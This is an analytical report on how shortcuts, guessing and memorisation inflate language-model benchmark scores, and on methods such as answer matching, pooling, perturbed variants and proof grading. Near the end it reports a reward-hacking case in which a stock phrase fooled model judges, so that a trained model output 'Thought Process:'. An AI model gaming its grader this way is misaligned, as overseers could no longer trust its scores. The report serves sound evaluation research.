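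A shortcut raises a model's score much less when the model can already solve most of the questions. Suppose a shortcut finds the right option 60 per cent of the time when a model can't solve a four-option question. A model that solves 95 per cent of the questions will score 98 per cent with the shortcut, less than 2 points above its score with blind guessing. A model that solves 20 per cent will score 68 per cent with the shortcut and 40 per cent with blind guessing. The gain is smaller still if the shortcut works mainly on easy questions that the model would have solved anyway.

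In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of inflated scores in 12 benchmarks. Their tool has three strong models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. It flags a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer but guess the wrong question. This stricter rule reduced the share of flagged questions in TruthfulQA from 83 to 6 per cent. In some of the excluded cases, the models may have remembered the question rather than inferred it, since the tool also found 47 per cent of TruthfulQA's questions online.

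Ten models then took the tests normally. Averaged over the benchmarks, they scored 73 per cent on flagged questions and 77 per cent on the others. With all questions pooled, there was almost no difference. Removing the flagged questions did not change the ranking of the ten models. If shortcuts inflated scores a lot, the models should have scored higher on the flagged questions, unless those questions were also harder to solve properly.

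SuperGPQA, one of the hardest of the 12 benchmarks, is an exception. The models scored 53 per cent on its flagged questions and 47 per cent on the rest. This fits the idea that shortcuts help most when a model doesn't know the answer, but it is only one benchmark, and flagged questions may differ from the others in subject or difficulty.

Badly written questions had a larger effect. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models scored 75 per cent on questions that broke at least two of 19 writing rules and 84 per cent on the rest. Removing the flawed questions changed some rankings. Adding options can create such faults. According to *BenchMarker*, 10 per cent of questions in MMLU and 22 per cent in MMLU-Pro have distractors that are actually correct. In one MMLU-Pro question about how much an atomic number changes, the accepted answer is "zero", and "does not change" counts as wrong.

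### Answer matching

The simplest way to prevent these shortcuts in a test is to remove the options. The answers are then harder to mark because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. In answer matching, the tested model answers freely, and a second model decides whether that answer means the same as the reference answer. The second model doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

Chandak and colleagues first tried this on the hardest MATH problems, where a program can check open answers reliably. They measured agreement with that program using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

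| Way of marking | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without the reference | 0.72 |
| The tested model judges each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

In 85 per cent of the disagreements for multiple choice, the model got the question right with options but wrong without them. Judging each option separately gave an average score of about 50 per cent, close to the 52 per cent from answer matching, but its low agreement means it often gave the model credit for the wrong questions. A realistic average score is therefore not enough to show that a marking method works.

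For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, where no program can mark the answers, people graded responses from four models. When recent models graded the answers by comparing them with the reference, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Removing the options from the GPQA questions lowered scores by more than 20 per cent, and the best model reached about 60 per cent.

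The rankings changed too, with small commercial chat models such as GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku rising and some open-weight models falling, including Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro. This is compatible with the stable rankings that Balepur and Rudinger found, because they changed the options to make shortcuts useless but still had the models choose between options. Answer matching also tests whether a model can produce an answer, and models may differ in that even if none of them uses shortcuts.

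Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in these tests, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider. Its main drawback is that many questions, such as those that begin "Which of the following", make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of their questions, and a larger share of those that remained were about science and mathematics. They also didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers, a risk that would be greater in training.

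### Answer pooling

Eltahir and colleagues keep the options but make them harder to eliminate. Their method, answer pooling, combines the options from several questions on the same text, image or topic into one list. The model must match each question to its answer and can use each option only once. Five questions with four options each produce a list of 20. Blind guessing gets all five right about once in 1.9 million attempts, compared with once in 1,024 when the questions are separate.

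They tested 18 models on eight benchmarks, and every model did worse with pooled options. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, before and after pooling. QuALITY asks questions about long passages.

| Model | QuALITY | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.5 → 92.3 | 89.8 → 88.6 | 88.7 → 81.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.6 → 56.2 | 76.5 → 68.7 | 65.5 → 50.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 86.3 → 74.6 | 72.5 → 51.8 | 51.1 → 37.6 |
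| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 → 46.7 | 42.6 → 25.0 | 31.6 → 23.4 |

The strongest model lost the least on QuALITY and MMLU-Pro, as expected if shortcuts matter mainly when a model doesn't know the answer. Model rankings stayed similar on the text benchmarks, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.97, but changed more on images and video, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.82. The researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the results don't show how much reasoning models would lose.

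The longer list does not itself make the task harder. When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions, keeping the list the same length, every text model did at least as well on QuALITY as with ordinary multiple choice. They call the points lost to pooling "elimination credit", meaning points that a model gained by ruling out a few weak options. This interpretation is a little too strong, because a model that eliminated nothing may still have understood the question well enough to choose among four options but not among 20 plausible ones.

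Some pooled questions also have more than one defensible answer. Screening models flagged 7.5 per cent of the QuALITY questions for this reason. Removing the affected groups raised the share that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered entirely correctly from 52 to 56 per cent.

Pooling should weaken clues in the style of the options, though it can't remove them. If right answers always looked different from wrong ones, a solver could get every ordinary question right without reading it. In a pool of five questions, the same solver could find the five right answers but would still have to match them to the questions, and guessing at random would give it a one-in-five chance on each question.

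In the pooled format, models also often guess when no right answer is available. In one version, Eltahir and colleagues deleted two of the five right answers in each QuALITY group and allowed the model to write "none". Seven of the eight open-weight models still chose an option for 87 to 100 per cent of the questions whose right answer was missing. When the same questions appeared separately, with "none of these" as an option, the rate fell for every model, to between 10 and 56 per cent.

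## Tests that change the answer

A model trained on the test questions may have memorised their answers, and removing the options or strengthening the distractors doesn't address this. A tester can check for it with answer perturbation, which means altering a question so that its correct answer changes and seeing whether the model's answer changes too. If the coat in the earlier example starts at 300 dollars instead of 200, a 20 per cent rise followed by a 20 per cent cut leaves it at 288 dollars, and a model that repeats the memorised 192 gets it wrong.

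Using several variants of a question also makes luck less likely. A blind guesser gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, but gets all three of three variants right only one time in 64, as long as the right letters are independent. A memorised answer can fit at most one of three variants with different answers. Always choosing C also gets at most one right if the correct letters all differ.

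Suppose a model can solve 10 per cent of the questions in any variant and guesses blindly on the rest, with a one-in-four chance of being right each time. When each question is asked once, 69 per cent of its right answers are lucky guesses. If it gets credit only for answering three variants of a question correctly, it earns credit on 11.4 per cent of the questions, and only about 12 per cent of those successes are due to luck.

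Some shortcuts still work, though. If the options scale with the price, to 225, 288, 360 and 432 for a 300-dollar coat, the careless solver who picks the option nearest the starting price gets the right answer. A better variant changes the percentages. A 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent cut leaves a 200-dollar coat at 150 dollars, so the careless solver will wrongly choose 190 if it is among the options.

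### Invented tables

The idea is older than today's language models. *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations* (Pasupat and Liang, 2016) used it to find programs that answered questions correctly by accident. One question was where an athlete last finished first. The athlete came first in Finland in 2003 and in Thailand in 2007, so the answer is Thailand. A program that picks the first-place race with the longest time also returns Thailand, but only because that race was a relay.

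The error shows up on an invented table in which the first-place finishes are in Germany in 2003, with a time of 180.32 seconds, and in China in 2005, with a time of 47.12 seconds. On this table, the right program returns China and the wrong one returns Germany.

On average, about 25,000 programs gave the right answer to a question on its original table. Pasupat and Liang made 30 new tables per question by resampling the entries in each column, and grouped the programs that gave the same output on every table. They chose the five tables that best separated the groups and asked crowd workers for the right answers on those five.

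The workers' answers ruled out 92.1 per cent of the accidentally correct programs on questions where the correct programs remained. But mistakes and ambiguous tables ruled out every program for 11.3 per cent of the questions. Allowing one disagreement in five reduced that share to 3 per cent, but ruled out only 78 per cent of the accidentally correct programs. Any rule that requires every answer to match is vulnerable to such mistakes. If 2 per cent of answer keys are wrong, about 10 per cent of questions with five variants have at least one wrong key.

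The method works better for programs than for language models, because the same program runs on every table. A language model writes a new response to each variant, and it may reason soundly about one and guess on the next. Suppose it reasons soundly in one response out of ten, whatever the variant, and otherwise guesses among four options. It will get all three variants right 3.4 per cent of the time, and 97 per cent of those passes will include at least one lucky guess. A single pass by a weak model is therefore little evidence of sound reasoning, but luck can't produce a high pass rate.

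### Three reasons for a lower score

Models usually score lower on changed questions for three main reasons. They may make fewer lucky guesses, they may no longer be able to rely on memory, or the new version may be harder. Only some comparisons can distinguish between these reasons.

| Comparison | What a difference points to |
|---|---|
| Average score on variants, against the share of questions with every variant right | Luck, but also occasional slips in sound reasoning |
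| Original questions, against variants that need the same method | Memory, if the variants are no harder and no less guessable |
| Public questions, against private or new ones, both changed in the same way | Memory |
| Variants that need the same method, against variants that need a new one | Difficulty |
| Models, against people facing the same change | Similar drops suggest difficulty |

### Replacing the right option

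Memorisation is a particular problem for multiple-choice tests, because a model only has to recognise an option it has already seen with the question.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, defines memorisation as reproducing previously seen text almost word for word, which usually works only if the question has barely changed. It warns against counting every correct recall as memorisation. For example, if a question asks for the definition of a logical fallacy, recalling the definition is a fair way to answer it, but remembering the answer to that particular test question is not.

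Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, devised a change that works in any subject. They replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which became the right answer. A model that has memorised the original option can no longer choose it. They applied this to 13,346 questions from MMLU and to 950 from a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. The table shows accuracy on the English versions, in per cent.

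| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, changed | Private exam, original | Private exam, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 | 92 | 77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 | 60 | 54 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 | 85 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 | 87 | 53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78 | 30 | 75 | 41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 | 72 | 14 |

Across 16 models, accuracy fell by an average of 57 per cent of its original value on MMLU and 50 per cent on the private exam. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take this as evidence that models rely heavily on memory. But accuracy fell almost as much on the private exam, which the models can't have memorised. Contamination might explain the seven-percentage-point difference, though the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty.

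Their comparison of languages doesn't support the contamination explanation either. If models had memorised the questions, they should have lost more in the original language than in translation. In both exams, the average loss was slightly larger in translation.

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9 per cent, far below the roughly 25 per cent expected from blind guessing, so it must have been avoiding the new option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues point out that "none of the others" is usually a wrong answer in real exams. A model that has learned this will do badly on the changed questions even if it has never seen the originals.

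The same change lowered scores in medicine. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on medical exam questions from MedQA and asked them to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 92.6 to 83.8 per cent, o3-mini's from 95.6 to 79.4, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 80.9 to 42.6. The test had only 68 questions, so DeepSeek-R1's drop is six questions. Bedi and colleagues argue that the changed questions require the same clinical reasoning, so a model that truly reasons should keep its score.

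### Is "none of the others" harder in itself?

That argument is unconvincing because people's scores fall too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which students' average score fell from 61.4 to 41.8 per cent when "none of the above" was the right answer, a loss of about 32 per cent of the original score. In the paper's own tests on MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 lost 28 per cent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33 per cent. The students and the models took different tests, but a drop of this size can clearly happen without a memorised answer key.

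Tam and colleagues found that scores fell by 30 to 50 per cent across 28 models when "none of the above" replaced the correct option. Scores stayed close to normal when it replaced a wrong option, so the models have trouble rejecting every other option, not understanding the phrase itself.

A missing correct answer is easier to notice when the solver can calculate the answer first, as in mathematics. In business ethics, the solver usually has to compare the options and choose the best, and one of the remaining options is always the best. The models lost 18 per cent of their score in college mathematics and 66 per cent in business ethics.

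Removing the right option can also leave another defensible answer. One MMLU question asks what to call an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo" looks reasonable. Tam and colleagues had GPT-4 screen the questions for such problems. It judged 73 per cent of the questions in science and technical subjects suitable, but only 50 per cent of those in the social sciences. Sánchez Salido and colleagues kept about 95 per cent of MMLU. In the medical study, a clinician checked 100 changed questions and only 68 passed.

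The large drops are therefore poor evidence of contamination and better evidence that many models pick the most plausible option instead of working out the answer. This habit also earns models undeserved rewards when the distractors are weak. The scores of the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fell least in both the general and the medical tests.

### Finishing half a question

A more direct test for memory is to show the model only the beginning of a question. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 MATH problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems. Lucky guesses can't explain that result, and the difficulty of the problems hardly matters because the model doesn't need to solve them. The model completed none of the problems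 in a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after the model came out.

Wu and colleagues also checked how often the model's continuation contained the right answer. The table shows the percentages when the model was given the whole question and when it was given only part of it.

| Model and test | Whole question | First 60% | First 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
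| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 43.6 | 15.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

On AIME 2024, the model got four of the 30 problems right whether it was given the whole question or less than half of it. On AIME 2025, it got five right when given the whole question and none when given only part of it. Blind guessing among a thousand possible answers would almost never produce the 2024 result, so memorization is by far the most likely explanation.

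The paper's main comparison is with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the right answer to 2.4 per cent of the partial MATH-500 problems. That model got only 1.6 per cent right with the whole question, so it would have scored badly on partial questions in any case. The Instruct version in the table is a fairer comparison. Its score of 15 per cent shows that a partial question sometimes contains enough information to solve the problem, or has an answer that is easy to guess, so not all of Qwen's 53.6 per cent comes from memory.

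A contaminated model can still score low on this test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell from 53.6 to 20.2 per cent when Wu and colleagues put the partial questions into the chat format that Qwen's developers supply. The newer Qwen3-14B-Base completed 43.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but the chat model, Qwen3-14B, completed only 7.4 per cent. The chat model has probably learned to respond to a text instead of continuing it, and may remember just as much as the base model.

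These results also affect the dispute over pass@k. Given the first 60 per cent of each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, Qwen2.5-7B, the base model in some of Yue and colleagues' comparisons, reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in four cases. With many tries, a base model might therefore recall some answers that it can't work out. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating scores on contaminated tests as measurements of memory rather than evidence of reasoning.

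### Freshly generated arithmetic

Wu and colleagues also built a test that no model could have seen. Their program, RandomCalculation, combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random expressions of 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) ÷ [(76/4) ÷ (19/5) − 35³] + 81²

and the answer is 8586.00036544592. Neither memory nor a blind guess will produce that number.

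Wu and colleagues used the test to examine why random rewards had improved Qwen on MATH-500. On the new problems, correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily, until it did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination.

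Memory probably contributed, but the new experiment also changed the kind of problem and the reward, so it can't show that memory was the only cause. The paper's measurements suggest another cause. Before any training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 per cent on MATH-500 in the chat format and 72.2 per cent without it. Much of its improvement in training could come from adapting to that format.

The change of reward shows what it costs to make answers this hard to guess. The models almost never matched all the decimals, so a simple right-or-wrong reward gave them too little to learn from. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. If a is the model's answer and b the right one, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

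reward = 1 − ½ × min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

In the example above, a solver who ignores the long middle term answers 8,586 and scores 0.9998. A rough estimate of 8,500 scores 0.495. Partial credit therefore brings back some of the near-miss problem that Egashira and colleagues found, where models learned to get close and stopped improving. With exact marking, RandomCalculation doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only arithmetic.

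### New numbers in competition problems

In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) turned problems from three school contests into templates to test more than arithmetic. One problem is to find the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The template replaces each 1 with a letter, a, and the area becomes 8a². A model that repeats the original answer, 8, from memory will be wrong when a is 2, because the area is then 32.

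Each problem has up to five variants. Yao and colleagues report a "loose" score, the average over all variants, and a "strict" score, which counts a problem only if the model gets every variant right. These are some results for AMC23, in per cent.

| Model | Original problems | Loose score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 73.9 | 72.0 | 57.0 |
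| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise the strict score and conclude that some models trained with reinforcement learning rely on superficial patterns. But the strict score would fall even for a model that never guesses or remembers answers. A model that knows the right method but makes a mistake in one response out of twenty gets all five variants right only 77 per cent of the time.

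The loose score is a better guide to memory because it is an average, so occasional errors don't compound. Skywork's loose score fell by only 1.9 points, so memory of the original answers can't have helped it much. Most of its 17-point loss on the strict score came from the rule that every variant must be right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 14 points on the loose score, which fits the evidence that it remembers many contest problems. Less convenient numbers in the variants could also explain part of that loss.

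The strict scores also support answer-only training. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-32B's strict score from 3.1 per cent to 69.8 per cent in DAPO-Qwen-32B and 51.5 per cent in SRPO-Qwen-32B. Memorised answers and lucky guesses would rarely be right on several variants, so the trained models must have become much better at solving these kinds of problem. However, a shortcut that works whatever the numbers are would still pass. So would a remembered answer on some templates, because their answer is the same for every variant.

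Stronger models lose less. DeepSeek-R1-0528, released in May 2025, solved all the original AMC23 problems and had a strict score of 96.4 per cent.

### Same method or new method

None of the *VAR-MATH* scores can show whether models did worse because memorized answers no longer helped or because the problems became harder. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating these causes, with two new versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Twelve doctoral students made the smallest edits they could, and the answer changes in both versions. The "simple" version needs the same method as the original, while the "hard" version needs a different, more difficult one.

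Huang and colleagues also split the problems by whether they came from MATH's training set, which developers are free to train on, or from its test set. Both groups had the same kinds of edits, so added difficulty should affect them about equally, but memorization should affect the training problems more.

| Model | Training problems, original | Training problems, simple | Test problems, original | Test problems, simple | All problems, hard |
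|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 32.3 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.1 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 26.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 68.9 | 61.0 | 64.4 | 63.5 | 39.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.9 | 93.3 | 94.8 | 97.4 | 78.5 |

MetaMath-13B lost 25 points on the training problems and nothing on the test problems. This is the clearest sign of memorization in any of these studies, since luck or harder variants would affect both groups. Llama shows a weaker version of the same pattern, and o1-mini barely shows it. With only 115 test problems, differences of a few points could be chance.

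On the simple versions, o1-mini scored 95.0 per cent overall, against 94.3 per cent on the originals, so changing the answer alone did not make the problems harder for it. Its 16-point loss on the hard versions must therefore come from the need for a new method.

A model can also remember a method and use it where it doesn't apply. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and the task is to find the probability that three randomly chosen presenters sit in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the hard version the presenters have an order, and the second must sit between the first and the third, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40 per cent of o1-mini's and 25 per cent of Claude's to this kind of memory. The samples are small,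 and a remembered method is hard to tell from a simple misreading of the question.

### Training on variants

Training on changed questions might remove the shortcuts they expose. Tam and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B. They gave it three versions of each MMLU training question: the original, one where "none of the above" was right, and one where it was wrong. They then trained the model to prefer its own correct responses to its incorrect ones.

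| Test questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU format | 63.2 | 63.6 |
| "None of the above" is right | 28.5 | 57.7 |
| "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1 | 54.7 |

The model's accuracy doubled on questions where "none of the above" was right, but fell on those where it was wrong. The model had evidently learned to choose that option more often. Its average over the two kinds of changed question rose from 46.3 to 56.2 per cent, but a weaker bias against the option could explain that rise without any improvement in reasoning. Its score on ordinary questions barely changed.

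Another approach is to reward a model only if it succeeds on every variant. This worked for Goldman and colleagues' parser and Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, where the output was a program or a rule that the verifier could apply to several inputs.

With ordinary written reasoning, the model has to answer each variant separately, so rewards become much rarer. Suppose a model solves an open-answer problem soundly one time in ten and never guesses correctly. Sixteen attempts at a single problem include at least one success 81 per cent of the time. Sixteen attempts at a set of three variants include one that solves all three only 1.6 per cent of the time, so GRPO would almost never produce a training signal. Developers could start with easier problems or give credit for two variants out of three, but partial credit would also reward some lucky guesses again.

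## Grading the proof as well as the answer

A grader who reads the argument can reject a lucky answer on a single problem, so a model doesn't have to solve several variants to earn credit. But graders make mistakes, and they disagree about how much of the argument a solution has to spell out.

### Finding a constant or choosing a relation

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) graded the steps in solutions to two kinds of question with very different answer spaces. Olympiad medallists wrote 200 new problems for the paper's benchmark, IneqMath. In 96 of them, the solver must find a constant, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. In the other 104, the solver chooses the relation between two expressions from six options: ≤, ≥, =, <, > or none of these.

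A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes five checks by language models. One compares the answer with the key. The other four test for conclusions drawn from a few special cases, missing steps, rounded numbers in place of exact ones, and arithmetic mistakes. The table shows the results as percentages.

| | Finding a constant | Choosing a relation |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | about 0 | 16.7 |
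| Always the most common answer | about 9 | 26.0 |
| Average model, right answer | 47.4 | 39.0 |
| Average model, right answer and sound steps | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Grok 3 mini, right answer | 72.9 | 70.2 |
| Grok 3 mini, right answer and sound steps | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| o3, right answer | 30.2 | 43.3 |
| o3, right answer and sound steps | 18.8 | 23.1 |

Over both kinds of problem, Grok 3 mini fell from 71.5 per cent to 6.0. If blind guessing explained such drops, they should be larger for relations, where a random pick is right one time in six. For the average model it was the other way round. About 9 per cent of its right constants came with sound steps, compared with 14 per cent of its right relations. (For o3 the shares were 62 and 53 per cent.)

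Guessing the most common relation can't explain the drop either. If every failed attempt at a relation problem ended in that guess, an average score of 39 per cent would mean sound reasoning on about 18 per cent of the problems, but only 5.5 per cent of solutions passed all five checks.

The constants are easier to guess than their answer space suggests, however. Sheng and colleagues print one solution in which the model had to find the smallest value of (a/(b+c))² + b/(c+a) + (c/(a+b))². The model tried a = b = c, which gives 1, and then a = 0 with b = c = 1, which gives 2, and concluded that the minimum was 1. That is correct, but two examples can't prove it. Many expressions in contest problems reach their extreme value when all the variables are equal, so a solver who tries only that case will often find the right constant. On average, 65 per cent of the solutions to constant problems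 relied on special cases in this way, compared with 55 per cent for relation problems.

### Is a missing justification a lucky guess?

Many of the solutions that failed may not have relied on luck. The most common fault was a missing step, which the judge found in 85 per cent of solutions on average. A model may have worked out the step and left it out, or treated it as well known. The rounding rule is also strict. A solution fails if it calculates with 1.414 instead of √2, even when the difference couldn't affect the conclusion.

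The judges also make mistakes, and a single wrong rejection fails a solution. On human-labelled solutions, the judge for missing steps was right 96 per cent of the time, but the judge for arithmetic only 71 per cent.

Reasoning from special cases is closer to guessing, and it was common even among right answers. Only 24 per cent of Grok 3 mini's solutions passed the check for this fault, although 71.5 per cent had the right answer. At least 66 per cent of the solutions with right answers must therefore have generalised from examples without justification. The judge for this fault was right 91 per cent of the time, so its mistakes are unlikely to account for most of these failures. The 6.0 per cent figure exaggerates how often Grok 3 mini guessed, but missing steps don't explain the whole drop.

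Problems that ask only for a proof leave no final answer to guess, but the grader's standard still affects the score. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave ten models 200 such problems, from middle school to university level. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 59.5 per cent, and o3 scored 32.5 per cent. The judge was another version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and when human graders disagreed with it, this was usually because it was too strict. It rejected some correct proofs because they used an unfamiliar theorem without proving it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) shows a similar effect with olympiad proofs marked out of 7. Counting a 6 as correct, as well as a 7, changed the measured accuracy of most model graders.

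### Human graders and newer models

Human graders who allow minor omissions find a smaller gap. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), or nearly been selected for it, graded 5,062 proofs by six models. When two graders marked the same proof, they agreed 90.4 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each grader was wrong about 5 per cent of the time.

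One part of the collection covers 112 problems from 2025 contests, all with final answers. Graders read only the solutions that reached the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar answer accuracy, but Gemini lost 8 per cent of its score when a valid proof was also required, while o3 lost almost 30 per cent.

Dekoninck and colleagues also write that only 59.5 per cent of o3's answers contained a correct proof. This is consistent with a loss of about 30 per cent if it refers to all the problems, in which case roughly 70 per cent of o3's right answers had a valid proof. If it referred only to the right answers, the loss would be about 40 per cent.

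Blind guessing can't explain o3's loss, because it would have lowered o3's answer accuracy too. The graders often saw models extend a pattern from small cases without proving it. Extending a pattern can produce the right answer much more reliably than guessing blindly.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* reports that 2026 models reached between 8.2 and 44.1 per cent of their right answers through shortcuts, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 correctly answered 48.1 and 46.9 per cent of hard science and mathematics problems respectively, but the judge attributed 21 per cent of GPT-5.5's right answers to shortcuts and only 11 per cent of Kimi K3's. Some newer models therefore reach few of their right answers through shortcuts, but these figures don't establish a trend, because the problems and the definition of a fault differ from those in the 2025 studies.

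The study's definition also covers some searches that prove the answer, such as one for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, searched for primes near 200,162 and multiplied them until the product matched. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so the match proves that the answer is correct.

The study's claim that its rates are lower bounds is doubtful. It makes the claim because its judge found only 61 per cent of the shortcuts that experts had identified, but figures from the same sample of 300 solutions imply that the experts considered about a third of the solutions the judge flagged to be sound. For a model that rarely takes shortcuts, the wrong flags could outnumber the missed cases, which would make the reported rate too high.

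Models may also guess because they seldom admit that they are stuck. Dekoninck and colleagues looked at more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found such an admission in only 114, all but five of them by o3. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, when models were told to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they had no valid derivation, they abstained on 27.3 per cent of a set of hard mathematics problems, and answer accuracy fell from 50.6 to 37.3 per cent. Correct answers that the judge attributed to shortcuts fell from 9.4 to 2.1 per cent of all responses, and correct answers without shortcuts fell from 41.2 to 35.2 per cent. The instruction removed most of the apparent shortcuts, but almost half of the lost accuracy came from answers that the judge had considered sound.

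### How accurate are model graders?

Grading a proof as right or wrong is also a task with two possible answers, so an accuracy figure can make a poor grader look good. Dekoninck and colleagues tested graders on 292 proofs, of which 36 per cent were correct. A grader that rejected every proof would have scored 64 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored 61.4 per cent and o3 scored 83.1 per cent. GPT-5 scored 89.3 per cent, close to the rate at which two humans agreed.

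Training can improve a small grader, but the gain may not carry over to other material. Training an 8B model on human verdicts with GRPO raised its accuracy on this test from 70.7 to 83.8 per cent. On university-level proofs, which were almost entirely absent from its training data, it scored 75.0 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent before the training.

Most models were worst at grading their own proofs. For example, o3 graded 76.9 per cent of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8 per cent of each other model's. If developers have a model grade itself during training, it may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

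Some AI graders are also much too lenient. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, the consensus grades of human experts came to 67.7 per cent, compared with 72.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 90.2 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

A developer can rely less on a grader by also checking the answer. Suppose a grader accepts 10 per cent of flawed solutions and rejects 10 per cent of sound ones. Its signal factor is 0.8. An answer check on four-option questions does almost as well, with a signal factor of 0.75, even if every flawed solution ends in a blind guess. If a solution has to pass both checks, and the grader's mistakes don't depend on whether the answer is right, only 2.5 per cent of flawed solutions earn the reward and the signal factor rises to 0.875. But on a question with a thousand equally likely answers, the answer check alone has a signal factor of 0.999. Adding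 this grader would lower it to about 0.9, because the grader rejects some sound solutions.

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, use both checks for this reason. Their 382 contest problems all have known answers, so they could use a cheaper model as the grader. It first compares the answer with the key, then checks that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact. Its combined verdict was right on 93.5 per cent of 200 solutions. They compared its verdicts with GPT-5.4's and examined only the disagreements by hand, so the figure doesn't account for mistakes that both models made.

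In training, a grader's average accuracy matters less than whether the model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which a single symbol or a stock opening phrase made language-model judges accept wrong answers. The average rate at which they did so rose to 80.6 per cent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 per cent for GPT-4o. When the researchers used a vulnerable judge as the reward, 94 per cent of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

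### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof removes the need for a grader's judgement. In a formal language such as Lean, the author writes the claim and the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If the reward for a yes-or-no question also requires a Lean proof, a model that correctly guesses "yes" gets no reward unless it also proves the claim.

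The drawback is that a model may be able to solve a problem but not write a formal proof of the solution. In the 2025 comparison by Dekoninck and colleagues, human graders accepted almost 83 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary written proofs on a set of problems from the Putnam, an American university contest. The best specialised model they tested, Goedel-Prover-V2, produced formal proofs for less than 19 per cent. They also cite a later system, Seed-Prover, which reached 50 per cent on the wider benchmark using repeated attempts and feedback.

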